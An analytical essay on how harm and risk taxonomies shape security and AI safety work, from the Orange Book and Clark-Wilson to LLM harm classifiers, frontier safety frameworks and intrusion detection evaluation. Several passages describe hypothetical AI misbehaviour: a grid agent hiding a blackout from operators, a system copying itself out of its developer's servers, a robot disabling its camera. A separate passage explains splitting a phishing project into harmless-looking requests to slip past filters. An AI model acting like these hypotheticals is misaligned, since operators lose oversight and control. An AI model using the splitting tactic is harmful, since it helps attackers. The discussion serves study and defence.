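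*Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) summarizes the two main mechanisms that Clark and Wilson proposed. A well-formed transaction is a change that keeps the records consistent and happens either completely or not at all. Separation of duty divides a process among several people so nobody can complete it alone.

Suppose a company wants 50 laptops at $1,000 each:

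1. An engineer submits a request for the laptops.
2. A purchasing clerk approves the request and orders the laptops from a supplier for $50,000.
3. A warehouse clerk counts the laptops when they arrive and records the number.
4. An accounts clerk compares the order, the delivery record and the supplier's bill, and authorizes payment only if they agree.

If the purchasing clerk sends the order to a fake supplier, no laptops will arrive, so the accounts clerk won't pay. If a real supplier sends only 45 laptops, the mismatch will show up before the accounts clerk pays. The fraud could still succeed if the purchasing clerk persuaded the warehouse clerk to record a false delivery.

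The payment is a well-formed transaction. The program subtracts $50,000 from both the company's cash and its debt to the supplier. If the computer fails halfway, the program cancels both changes. The accounts clerk can't edit either balance directly, and the system records every payment for auditors.

To enforce this, the system stores permissions in groups of three: a user, a program and the data the program may change. The accounts clerk can change the supplier's balance only through the payment program. The Orange Book's model used pairs of subjects and objects, although participants in the 1987 workshop concluded that the two approaches were compatible. The Bell–LaPadula rules wouldn't help here, because all four employees could have the same clearance and all the records the same level. The mandatory rules would then let any of them change anything.

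### A new category attracts researchers

Six months after the paper appeared, 38 researchers, designers, security managers and consultants met for three days at Bentley College in Massachusetts to discuss it. The sponsors included the National Computer Security Center, which ran the Orange Book evaluations. Five working groups examined Clark and Wilson's rules, and the National Bureau of Standards planned a second workshop. Some participants hoped the model would become the basis for integrity criteria comparable to the Orange Book, while others wanted to "demythologize" it.

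More research followed. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992) cites a 1988 paper on implementing Clark and Wilson's policy and papers from 1988 and 1990 on separation of duty. A list of research from NIST includes a 1997 paper that worked out necessary and sufficient conditions for separating duties safely.

This is fairly good evidence that naming a harm can direct research toward it. Clark and Wilson's paper brought researchers' attention to a problem that accountants already understood well. Businesses had long used double-entry bookkeeping, and MITRE researchers had modeled integrity in the early 1970s. Banks already worried more about altered transactions than about leaked ones, a point made by Schaefer and also by MacKenzie and Pottinger.

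The workshop also provides a small example of categories influencing how experts think. According to Katzke and Ruthberg's volume, the Orange Book had shaped many participants' background thinking. In the Orange Book, "mandatory" controls meant rules that compare security labels. Participants decided that this definition was "too narrow" and that it "usurps the natural language meaning", and agreed to use the word for any rule that users can't change. Under the older definition, Clark and Wilson's rules wouldn't have counted as mandatory.

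### How far the Orange Book changed practice

The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria expected vendors to start at C2 and then move up, but few did. Of the 76 evaluations in Lipner's count, 61 were at B1 or below and only four were at A1. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems and never recovered its costs. DEC canceled the VAX kernel in 1990, after a successful field test, because it expected too few sales. Lipner made that decision, so he had a personal stake in the history he later wrote.

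Cost and delay explain much of this. Developing and evaluating a highly secure system took years, and by the end its hardware was often out of date. The VAX kernel was for shared mainframes, while customers were moving to workstations, and it didn't support Ethernet, the usual way to connect computers in an office. Export controls shrank the market further. When Honeywell considered an A1 rating for SCOMP's successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would give it access to at most 5% more of the market than B3, so the company aimed for B3.

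Government buyers didn't behave as the criteria assumed either. Some agencies asked for strong security and then waived the requirement. Others demanded A1 when B1 would have been enough, and one asked for the nonexistent A2 so that its system wouldn't become obsolete.

A purchasing rule had more effect. In 1987 the government required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors completed 20 evaluations from 1984 to 1990 and 56 from 1991 to 1998. The rule probably caused part of this increase, since agencies could hardly buy a commercial operating system without a C2 evaluation. Logins and records of security events are now standard, but Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway.

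A rating also didn't guarantee much security in use. In 1996, Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to a machine with no network connection and its floppy drives disabled. By the late 1990s, independent researchers were finding flaws in commercial products, and rated products did no better under attack than unrated ones.

The effect on research was stronger. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book diverted significant effort by security researchers into "blind alleys", including mandatory secrecy controls that customers didn't use. But some of that work began before the Orange Book was written. By the late 1970s, the Defense Department's research agency was funding at least four secure operating systems, and the first draft of the criteria named three of them as candidates for A1. Class A1 described research that the government was already paying for, and then helped keep that research going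 by making it the official standard.

Schaefer disagrees with Lipner's overall verdict. He blames the shortage of secure products largely on slow evaluations and vague wording, and he still thinks a short, strict list was better than the flexible schemes that replaced it. By both accounts, the Orange Book steered government-funded work much more than it steered the wider market.

### Harm lists for language models

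Developers of language models also test and filter by harm, but they start from a broader list. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models, sorts harmful requests into seven groups:

- cybercrime
- chemical and biological weapons, and drugs
- copyright violations
- misinformation
- harassment
- other illegal activities
- general harm

A quarter of the 400 text requests in HarmBench concern copyright. Few people would say that copyright accounts for a quarter of the danger from AI, so the mix of requests depends heavily on who writes the list. Mazeika and colleagues also used the benchmark to test their own new defense, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker has added text designed to make it comply.

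The AILuminate benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories. They include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, defamation and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. It grades products on how often their answers fall into these categories, compared with reference models.

The clearest link from a list to a defense is Llama Guard, a language model from Meta that classifies messages to and from a chatbot. Inan, Upasani and colleagues introduced it in *Llama Guard* (2023). It works in three steps:

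1. The developer gives Llama Guard a list of harm categories with definitions, followed by the conversation.
2. Llama Guard labels the user's latest message, or the chatbot's latest answer, as safe or unsafe.
3. If the label is "unsafe", it also names the categories that the message violates, and the developer's software can block the message.

The first version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, had six categories of harm. In 2024 Meta released Llama Guard 2, with categories based on the MLCommons taxonomy. Meta trained the classifier to recognize those categories, so the list determined which harms the defense was built to detect. Developers can supply a different list, but the classifier may be less accurate on harms it wasn't trained to recognize.

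### Thresholds for the most severe harms

AI companies also have policies for the most dangerous abilities a model might acquire. These policies set a threshold in each domain, such as giving a person with basic training substantial help in making a biological weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, the company has to add safeguards. The table compares three company frameworks with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

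| Document | Version | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research and development |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | September 2025 | The same four kinds of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and development, misalignment |
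| EU code of practice | July 2025 | The same four kinds of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |

A few of these entries, such as loss of control, describe a cause of harm more than the harm itself. The weapons domains have had the most visible effect on defenses. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold for these weapons. The new filters covered help with such weapons, while existing measures still handled most other misuse.

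Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the underlying method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Researchers write a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content, and a language model generates many examples of each. The researchers use these examples to train one classifier that checks prompts and another that checks answers as the model writes them. In an automated test, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by about 24%.

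The domain list clearly determined the scope of these filters. But concern that biological weapons could kill enormous numbers of people may explain both the list and the filters. OpenAI's 2025 framework is a better test of steering because it stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category and left the problem to other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation the same year. If OpenAI's work on persuasion later fell behind Google DeepMind's, and neither cost nor evidence of harm explained the difference, the change in categories would be a likely cause.

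### Removing dangerous material from training

Output filters don't protect a model with open weights, but its developer can remove material on a dangerous subject from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text related to biological threats. The resulting models knew much less about the subject, and attackers found it hard to restore the knowledge through further training. But the models could still use dangerous information included in a prompt.

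The Chinese company Moonshot applied a similar defense to cyberattacks in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

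The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but canceled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. A model that is good at programming can probably work out many attacks from general knowledge of how software works, and Moonshot couldn't remove that knowledge without making the model less useful. Knowledge of biological threats may be easier to isolate, because ordinary users rarely need the most dangerous details.

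### What a harm filter can't see

Roughly, a filter like Llama Guard gives a message a score for each category on its list and blocks the message if any score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and an attacker gets three answers whose highest scores are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, all three will pass, whatever the attacker does with them afterwards.

For example, someone planning to steal passwords might ask for a polite notice reminding staff to renew their accounts, the code for a simple login page, and instructions for emailing a large group. Office workers and web designers ask for these things every day. None of the answers belongs in the cybercrime category, but together they give the attacker much of what they need. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would block all three, along with an enormous number of harmless requests.

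Llama Guard reads earlier messages in a conversation, so it might detect the pattern if all three requests were in the same conversation. It can't if the attacker splits them across separate conversations or three different chatbots. Adding more categories wouldn't solve this, because the existing categories already cover the finished attack.

By 1970, a task force of military researchers examining shared computers had pointed out that a weapon's range might be more sensitive than the data used to calculate it. A system called ADEPT-50 gave each new file the highest security level of any file the user had opened in that session, so it could never give the new file a higher level than all of those files. If they were all unclassified, the new file would be unclassified too, even if it revealed a secret.

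### The case for harm lists

Unlike lists of mechanisms, harm lists also stay relevant when attackers change their methods. A filter that recognizes instructions for making nerve gas can block them whether the attacker used a cipher, a fictional story or a trick that nobody has seen before. The no-write-down rule likewise stopped the altered calendar program without anyone knowing how the spy had altered it.

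Harm categories also help people set priorities. A company can't defend equally well against everything, and most people would want it to spend more on preventing biological attacks than on preventing rude jokes. Legislators and the public can take part in that decision. They can debate whether a chatbot should help with weapons or give medical advice, but few could say whether competing objectives deserve more attention than mismatched generalization.

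The Orange Book suited the military, which cared most about disclosure. Its list of harms became a problem when the government expected banks and other businesses to share that priority. Clark and Wilson responded by naming the harm that businesses feared and proposing defenses against it. Naming a harm helps when it is missing from the list, but when an attacker splits a listed harm among many requests that are each acceptable, the defender needs to judge those requests together.

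## Misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks

Suppose a city loses power for two days. A list of harms would have one entry for this, such as damage to infrastructure, but AI could contribute to the blackout in at least four ways:

- Misuse is harm that a person intends. A hacker uses an AI model to break into the grid's control system.
- Misalignment is harm that the AI system itself pursues against its developer's wishes. An AI agent runs the grid, and its training rewarded low costs so heavily that it cuts off a district and hides this from the operators.
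- An accident, or mistake, is harm that comes from an error. The agent overloads a transmission line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance.
- A structural risk is harm for which no single party is responsible. Competing power companies let their agents run the grid with less and less spare capacity, because any company that kept more would lose customers. A heat wave then uses up what is left.

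Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, mostly sort risks by cause in this way. The number of categories and the borders between them have changed over the past decade.

### From accidents to four causes

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, covered only accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design. They sorted accidents "according to where in the process things went wrong", and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

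- The designer chooses the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest route, or it switches off its own camera so that it sees no mess.
- The objective is right, but checking it is expensive. The robot can't ask the office staff about every object before throwing it away.
- The objective is right, but the robot learns badly. It experiments with a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or uses methods from the office that are dangerous in a factory.

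Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today". They left privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy to others, though they called research on these topics urgent. They also separated security from abuse. Security covers attacks on legitimate AI systems, such as a criminal fooling a face recognition system, and abuse covers the use of AI to attack people, such as a criminal training a hacking program.

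By 2019 many analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories tend to direct attention to "the last step in a causal chain", meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective on how technology and people's incentives change each other.

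One of their examples is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to track submarines and missiles, a country might fear losing that ability and escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems, and nobody would have misused one.

Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm divides risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say they wanted to group "pathways to harm that can be addressed through similar mitigation strategies", so they sorted risks by which party, if any, has bad intent. The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent the severe ones. It leaves out structural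 risks because each often needs its own solution, and because an AI developer can't easily create the norms or institutions required.

The latest *International AI Safety Report* groups risks into three categories. The policy institute IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists them as malicious use, malfunctions (which include unreliable systems and possible loss of control) and systemic risks (which include effects on jobs and human autonomy). Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes systemic risks as broader harms to society from widespread use. More than 100 experts contributed to the report and 29 countries nominated advisers, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department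 of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* notes, so its categories organize evidence and don't assign work to anyone.

The table shows roughly where each scheme puts the four causes.

| Scheme | A person intends the harm | The AI system pursues it | Someone or something errs | No single party is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Abuse (left to others) | Accident | Accident | Policy (left to others) |
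| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Structure |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistake | Structural risk |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunction | Malfunction | Systemic risk |

The word "accident" has narrowed over time. In 2016 it covered a robot that switches off its camera to earn a better score, which Shah and colleagues would call misalignment. A count of papers on "accidents" would therefore show a decline even if researchers had kept working on the same problem.

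### Where the borders are unclear

Shah and colleagues call an AI system misaligned if it "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly, to cover any case where the relevant information is somewhere in the model or its training process. For example, a model that rejects loan applications from a minority group is misaligned if some part of it responds to the applicants' background, even though it has no plan to harm them. A model that jokes about death with a user at a funeral has made a mistake rather than being misaligned, because nobody told it about the funeral.

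Some cases belong in two categories. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it out of the company's computers, which would also be misuse. Shah and colleagues recommend using the defenses for both, and state that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

Misuse and misalignment are both defined as involving harm that the developer doesn't want, so neither term applies when a developer builds a model to help a small group seize power. The harm isn't structural either, because somebody intends it. The 2016 definition of abuse would cover this case, since it requires only that an adversary controls the system.

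Negligence is also hard to classify. A company that releases a product despite known dangers doesn't intend the harm, but "accident" may sound too forgiving. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader placed negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind plan, replied that people do blame companies for accidents, such as Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural", rather than "accident", suggested that nobody in particular was at fault.

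The death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in 2018 shows why the label matters. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that commentators first blamed the car's vision system, as people would if they saw the crash as a technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the project.

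Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to argue for changing incentives through regulation and liability. However, the crash may not be structural under the DeepMind definition, because leaving one safety control on would have prevented it. It is also limited evidence that categories steer defenses, because although the first explanation was wrong, investigators found the disabled brake without a new category.

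### Different causes, different remedies

The blackout shows why developers want to separate risks by cause. Banning the hacker's account would do nothing about an agent that hides its actions, and training the agent better wouldn't make competing companies keep more spare capacity. A list organized by harm would group these cases together, even though different people would have to fix them.

For misuse, Shah and colleagues start by testing whether a model has dangerous abilities. If it does, they recommend training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, limiting risky functions to approved users and preventing theft of the model. Researchers with experience with misuse in other fields can help. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that people concerned about misuse often turn to experts in biotechnology.

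Spreading a harmful project over many harmless-looking requests is clearly misuse, because the definition depends on the user's intent. But one proposed defense is to restrict users who often trigger safety monitors, and someone who splits up a project this way might never trigger one. Limiting access to approved users could help, though it would also shut out many honest people.

To address misalignment, Shah and colleagues recommend using AI systems to help people judge work that is too difficult to check alone, training models on a wider range of situations, and studying models' internal workings (interpretability). In case these measures fail, they would treat the model like an untrusted employee, limiting its access and monitoring its actions. Unlike the rogue administrator that the STRIDE memo set aside, the model is software that the developer can inspect and restrict.

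The remedies for mistakes are familiar from engineering. Developers can release a system in stages, check its actions before it carries them out, and keep it away from decisions with extreme stakes.

Addressing structural risks requires laws, agreements and institutions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend bringing in social scientists and historians, who study how wars and other disasters can happen without anyone wanting them. They add that international problems are harder to solve because no authority stands above countries the way a regulator stands above companies.

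Shah and colleagues defined these categories to fit the defenses, so a match between the two isn't evidence that the categories steered which defenses were built. They also had practical reasons for leaving out structural risks. But the division can still affect later research, because a team that plans its work around misuse and misalignment has no task that would lead it to a structural problem.

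The categories can also hide conflicts between remedies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that does what people want may be more useful to terrorists as well as doctors. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment without this drawback is possible in principle, and recommend combining it with better resistance to attack, restrictions on what AI systems can do and good governance. A company that gave each category to a separate team would need someone to check whether one team's work was making another's problem worse.

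### Losing influence without an attacker

Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that people lose control over their societies in small steps as AI systems take over more of their work and decisions. Shah and colleagues give it one line in their list of structural risks, citing a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument for taking seriously the risk that AI could weaken ordinary people's power. Ordinary people have some power today because companies, governments and cultures need their labor, thinking and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI systems replace people in each of these roles, those threats may have less effect.

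In a hypothetical country, a car maker replaces its assembly workers with robots, the tax office automates its decisions and newspapers use AI to write most articles. Each organization saves money. Twenty years later, a strike can't stop production, no official can refuse an unjust order, and few journalists remain to report it. Nobody misused the systems or made an obvious error, and each system did what its owner wanted.

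The DeepMind scheme can classify this problem as structural, but mostly by ruling out the other three areas. The label doesn't identify a remedy. A court might require human officials for some decisions, while a legislature might give workers a share of the income from automation, and these measures have little in common. Shah and colleagues suggest that better alignment would at least help governments carry out whatever solution they choose. But better alignment could also speed up the problem, because employers have more reason to replace people with systems that follow instructions reliably.

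Other schemes divide the same process differently. The international report puts loss of control under malfunctions and human autonomy under systemic risks, so a researcher interested in gradual loss of control might have to look under both. Chin's framework treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). This separation makes it easier to see that a society could lose control without any system malfunctioning.

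### Harm from many agents

Several AI systems can also cause harm together even when each behaves acceptably by itself. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) calls harms that come from how the systems interact "multi-agent risks". The systems' incentives may lead them into conflict or collusion, or one failure may set off others.

Suppose 100 investment funds use AI agents to trade the same stock. Each fund tells its agent to sell if the price drops 2%, which is a common way to limit losses, and each sale lowers the price by another 0.2 percentage points. Bad news causes a 2% drop, all 100 agents sell, and the price falls 22% in total. If one fund had told its agent not to sell, the drop would have been 21.8%.

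This fits Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risk as harm that nobody could have prevented by changing one person's behavior or one system. The example fits less well if there are only ten funds, whose agents sell at drops of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, and each sale lowers the price by one percentage point. A 1% drop would then set off all ten sales, for a total drop of 11%. But if the third agent didn't sell, the drop would stop at 3%. One fund could have prevented most of the harm, although its instructions were no less reasonable than the others'.

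Shah and colleagues say that the causes of structural risks develop slowly enough for people to counteract them. Whether the crash meets this condition depends on how far back one traces its cause. The agents might finish selling in minutes, but similar instructions might take years to spread through the industry.

Reviewers would find nothing wrong with any one agent. Stock exchanges have a defense that doesn't depend on finding a faulty trader. They judge the market as a whole and pause trading after a large drop in price.

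### What the AI Risk Repository counts

The AI Risk Repository, run by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, is a database of risks from published frameworks. Slattery and colleagues used 74 documents for the March 2026 version. Their original search found 17,288 records. Using software that predicted which were relevant, they screened 7,945 of these, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. They later added 31 that experts recommended. They extracted 1,725 risks and adapted two existing classification schemes until most risks fitted.

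One scheme sorts risks by cause. Of the risks described in enough detail to classify, 42% came from AI systems and 38% from people, while intentional and unintentional harm each made up 35%. These shares depend heavily on which documents the researchers include. In the first version, AI systems accounted for 51% and people for 34%, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. The scheme has no separate category for structural causes. Its third option, "other", combines harm from interactions between people and AI with harm whose cause was unclear.

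The second scheme has seven broad domains, divided into 24 narrower groups. Frameworks covered eight of the 24 groups on average, with a range of one to 20. More than 75% of frameworks discussed the safety and failures of AI systems, and more than 75% discussed socioeconomic or environmental harm. Only 7%, or about five documents, mentioned multi-agent risks, and 3% mentioned the welfare of AI systems.

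The gap between 75% and 7% is partly due to how the risks are grouped. A framework counts toward a domain if it mentions any risk within it. Multi-agent risk is one of six groups in the AI safety and failures domain, so it is bound to appear less often than the domain as a whole.

Gradual disempowerment has no figure, though parts of it appear in the database under loss of human agency, concentration of power and the declining value of human work. Someone who looked for it by name might wrongly conclude that researchers had ignored it.

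### Neglect or low priority

Neil Thompson, one of the repository's creators, told ITPro that the team wanted to notice if everyone focused on one risk while "overlooking others of similar importance". The repository alone can't show whether this is happening, because Slattery and colleagues didn't record how likely or severe each risk was. They also excluded documents about a single kind of risk, so a detailed study of multi-agent failures wouldn't count. The repository counts how often frameworks mention a risk and doesn't measure the work done to defend against it.

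In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate the 24 groups of risk over three rounds, showing them one another's answers between rounds. Multi-agent risks were listed as an area of expertise by 109 of them, compared with 68 for competitive dynamics and 34 for environmental harm. The experts chose their own labels, and most worked on AI risk professionally, but the field has probably at least thought of multi-agent failures. These failures may have seemed less important or too new to include in general frameworks, or the frameworks may have been written with single chatbots in mind.

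Two of the five risks the experts rated most severe are structural. Competitive dynamics, in which developers or countries cut corners to win a race, scored 3.49 out of 5, the same score as dangerous capabilities and as weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power scored 3.47. The experts estimated the probability that, by 2030, each would cause a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

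| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts who gave these ratings may worry about AI more than most people do, and each rated only risks within their own expertise. Saeri and colleagues also warn that gradual social changes may be harder to picture as catastrophes than attacks are, so the experts may have rated structural risks too low by comparison.

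The fall from 16.6% to 7% suggests that the experts thought competitive dynamics could be reduced considerably. That would strengthen a claim of neglect, although the experts weren't asked about specific measures or their cost. None of the three company frameworks compared earlier has a domain for competition or concentration of power, but the companies are almost certainly aware of the race because they are taking part in it. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down alone loses business, while the benefits go to everyone. Such a company has a reason to leave the problem to governments even if its taxonomy includes competition.

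## What counts as one attack in intrusion detection

Network defenders can miss an attack if they judge one event at a time, because a single break-in can involve several logins, weeks of waiting and thousands of packets, the small units in which computers send data. People who design intrusion detection software have to decide how much of this activity the software should examine at once.

An intrusion detection system collects data from a computer or network and looks for signs of an attack. Usually it alerts a human analyst, who decides what to do. *A Database of Computer Attacks for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kendall, 1999) describes several approaches, the most common of which is to look for known patterns, or signatures. For example, a detector can catch the "Ping of Death", an oversized network message that made some computers restart, by flagging any ping larger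 than 64 kilobytes. Signatures tend to miss new attacks. Anomaly detection can find some of them by learning what normal activity looks like and flagging large departures from it, but it raises false alarms when honest users behave unpredictably.

### The 1998 evaluation

In 1998 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid MIT Lincoln Laboratory to compare the detectors that DARPA was funding. The lab needed recordings of network traffic that contained known attacks. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that real recordings would have revealed private messages and security weaknesses, and that removing all the sensitive material proved too difficult. The lab therefore built a private network that imitated a small Air Force base. Its 11 computers appeared to be thousands, and programs simulated secretaries, programmers and managers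 sending email, browsing the web and editing files.

The recordings covered nine weeks according to Kendall, though some later accounts give ten. Six research groups received seven weeks of data with labeled attacks for tuning their detectors, then searched for attacks in two more weeks that were unlabeled. There were 311 attacks in four categories, excluding a few longer scenarios.

| Category | What the attacker does | Attacks |
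|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Makes a computer or service unusable | 99 |
| Remote to user | Gets into a computer from outside, without an account | 34 |
| User to superuser | Turns an ordinary account into one with full control | 114 |
| Probing | Scans computers for weaknesses | 64 |

Kendall used the categories to choose which attacks the lab tested, reasoning that a few from each category could represent the rest. This supports the first premise of the steering argument, that researchers write test cases for the threats on their list. The lab also published its results by category.

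### Attacks that look nothing alike

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that the categories describe the attacker's goal, while a detector has only the traces an attack leaves. Three of the denial-of-service attacks show the difference. The Land attack freezes a computer with a single packet that has the same source and destination address. A mailbomb sends one person about 10,000 emails. The Back attack asks a web server for an address containing thousands of slashes. McHugh wrote that from the viewpoint of most detectors, such attacks have "almost nothing in common".

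The scheme also puts attacks that look similar into different categories. Suppose a program can't handle a message longer than 1,000 characters. If an attacker sends 2,000 random characters to crash it, the attack counts as denial of service. If the 2,000 characters include instructions for taking over the computer, it counts as a remote-to-user attack. A detector that checks message length would catch both.

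The 1998 results fit this criticism, because training on one attack helped detect others in its category only when they left similar traces. At no more than about 10 false alarms a day, the best systems detected nearly 97% of probes and up to about 70% of user-to-superuser attacks, but only 65% of denial-of-service attacks and under 35% of remote-to-user attacks. Lippmann and colleagues explain that the new probes resembled the old ones. The new user-to-superuser attacks exploited different flaws, but most ended in the same visible way, with the intruder opening a command window that had full control of the computer. The new remote-to-user attacks used different network services and methods, and the detectors missed almost all of them.

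McHugh also complained about the number of attacks in each category. Probes were by far the most common attacks that organizations reported, but they made up only a fifth of the attacks in the data. The mix affects any overall score, and DARPA wanted a single figure for comparing systems. A detector that matched the best result in every category would catch about 66% of the attacks in the two test weeks. If 90% of attacks were probes and the others kept their relative proportions, it would catch about 93%.

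Detectors also can't observe intent. One computer may probe another just to check whether a service is available. The lab could label a probe as an attack because its own staff had sent it, but an analyst looking at the same packets might have no way to tell. Many organizations deliberately ignored short scans, which were frequent and rarely led to anything worse. A detector set up to ignore them would have lost points in the evaluation.

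### Other ways to sort the same attacks

McHugh suggested three alternatives. The first sorts attacks by the part of the network software they affect, which indicates what a detector has to do to find them.

| What the detector has to do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Count packets | Smurf and UDP storm, which flood a network with traffic |
| Check the structure of packets | Land, Ping of Death and Teardrop, which use malformed packets |
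| Keep track of unfinished connections | SYN flood, which opens connections and never completes them |
| Reassemble messages and read them as the receiving program would | Back and other attacks on web servers |

A defender could use this scheme to build small, specialized detectors and place each one close to the software it protects. Extending these detectors to block the attacks they detect would take little more work.

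The second alternative depends on whether the attacker has to complete a handshake, the exchange of short messages that opens a normal connection. An attacker who doesn't need a reply can put a false return address on every packet. One who has to complete the handshake reveals the address of a computer they are using, although that computer may belong to another victim. The distinction would help a defender build a system that responds to attacks, because blocking the source address makes sense only if the address is real.

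The third sorts attacks by how much damage they could do to the organization that owns the computers. This would help defenders decide which alarms to look at first, and McHugh thought it might suit the evaluation's sponsors better.

McHugh thought that categories based on traces would have explained the results better, but called this "pure speculation". Regrouping the attacks might also have changed which systems ranked highest. He couldn't check, because the lab's public reports didn't give results for individual systems.

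### A percentage of what?

McHugh suspected that the taxonomy mattered less than what he called the unit-of-analysis problem, the choice of what a detector judges at one time. A simple detector may search each packet for a pattern and keep no record of it afterward, so its unit is the packet. Another may follow a session, meaning one complete exchange between two computers, before classifying it.

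The unit determines what a false alarm rate means. The 1998 test data had about 66,000 normal sessions a day. If the average session has 20 packets, that makes about 1.32 million packets a day. A detector that raises 10 false alarms a day would then have a rate of about one per 6,600 sessions, or one per 132,000 packets. On a network with ten times as much traffic of the same kind, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day.

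| Unit | False alarm rate on the test network | Rate on the busier network |
|---|---|---|
| Packet | 0.00076% | 0.00076% |
| Session | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| Day | 10 per day | 100 per day |

The detector is equally accurate in all six cells. DARPA had set a goal of 0.1% for false alarms without specifying the unit. On the test network, 0.1% of sessions would be 66 false alarms a day, and 0.1% of packets would be 1,320. Lippmann and colleagues considered a system almost unusable if it raised hundreds of false alarms a day, so a detector could meet DARPA's goal when measured by packets and still be almost unusable.

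Even with a low false alarm rate, most alarms can be false, because intrusions are rare. In McHugh's example, a detector makes a million decisions, 20 of which involve real intrusions. It catches all 20 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000, so 98% of its alarms are false. If the million decisions covered one day and included five intrusions, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.0095% or lower to keep the total within the lab's limit of 100 alarms a day. That is less than a tenth of the rate DARPA had asked for.

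Other researchers had criticized an earlier version of this calculation. They argued that a detector can immediately discard packets of a type that no known attack uses, so it makes far fewer difficult decisions and can tolerate a higher error rate on them. McHugh partly agreed, but thought the objection showed why DARPA needed to decide on the unit first.

Lincoln Laboratory preferred to report false alarms per day. Mell, Hu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the evaluations, defend this choice in *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003). They accept that a percentage needs a unit, but note that outsiders often can't tell what unit a commercial product uses. McHugh traced the daily figure to software that detected particular words in recorded speech. Its military users could handle only a limited number of alarms, whether true or false.

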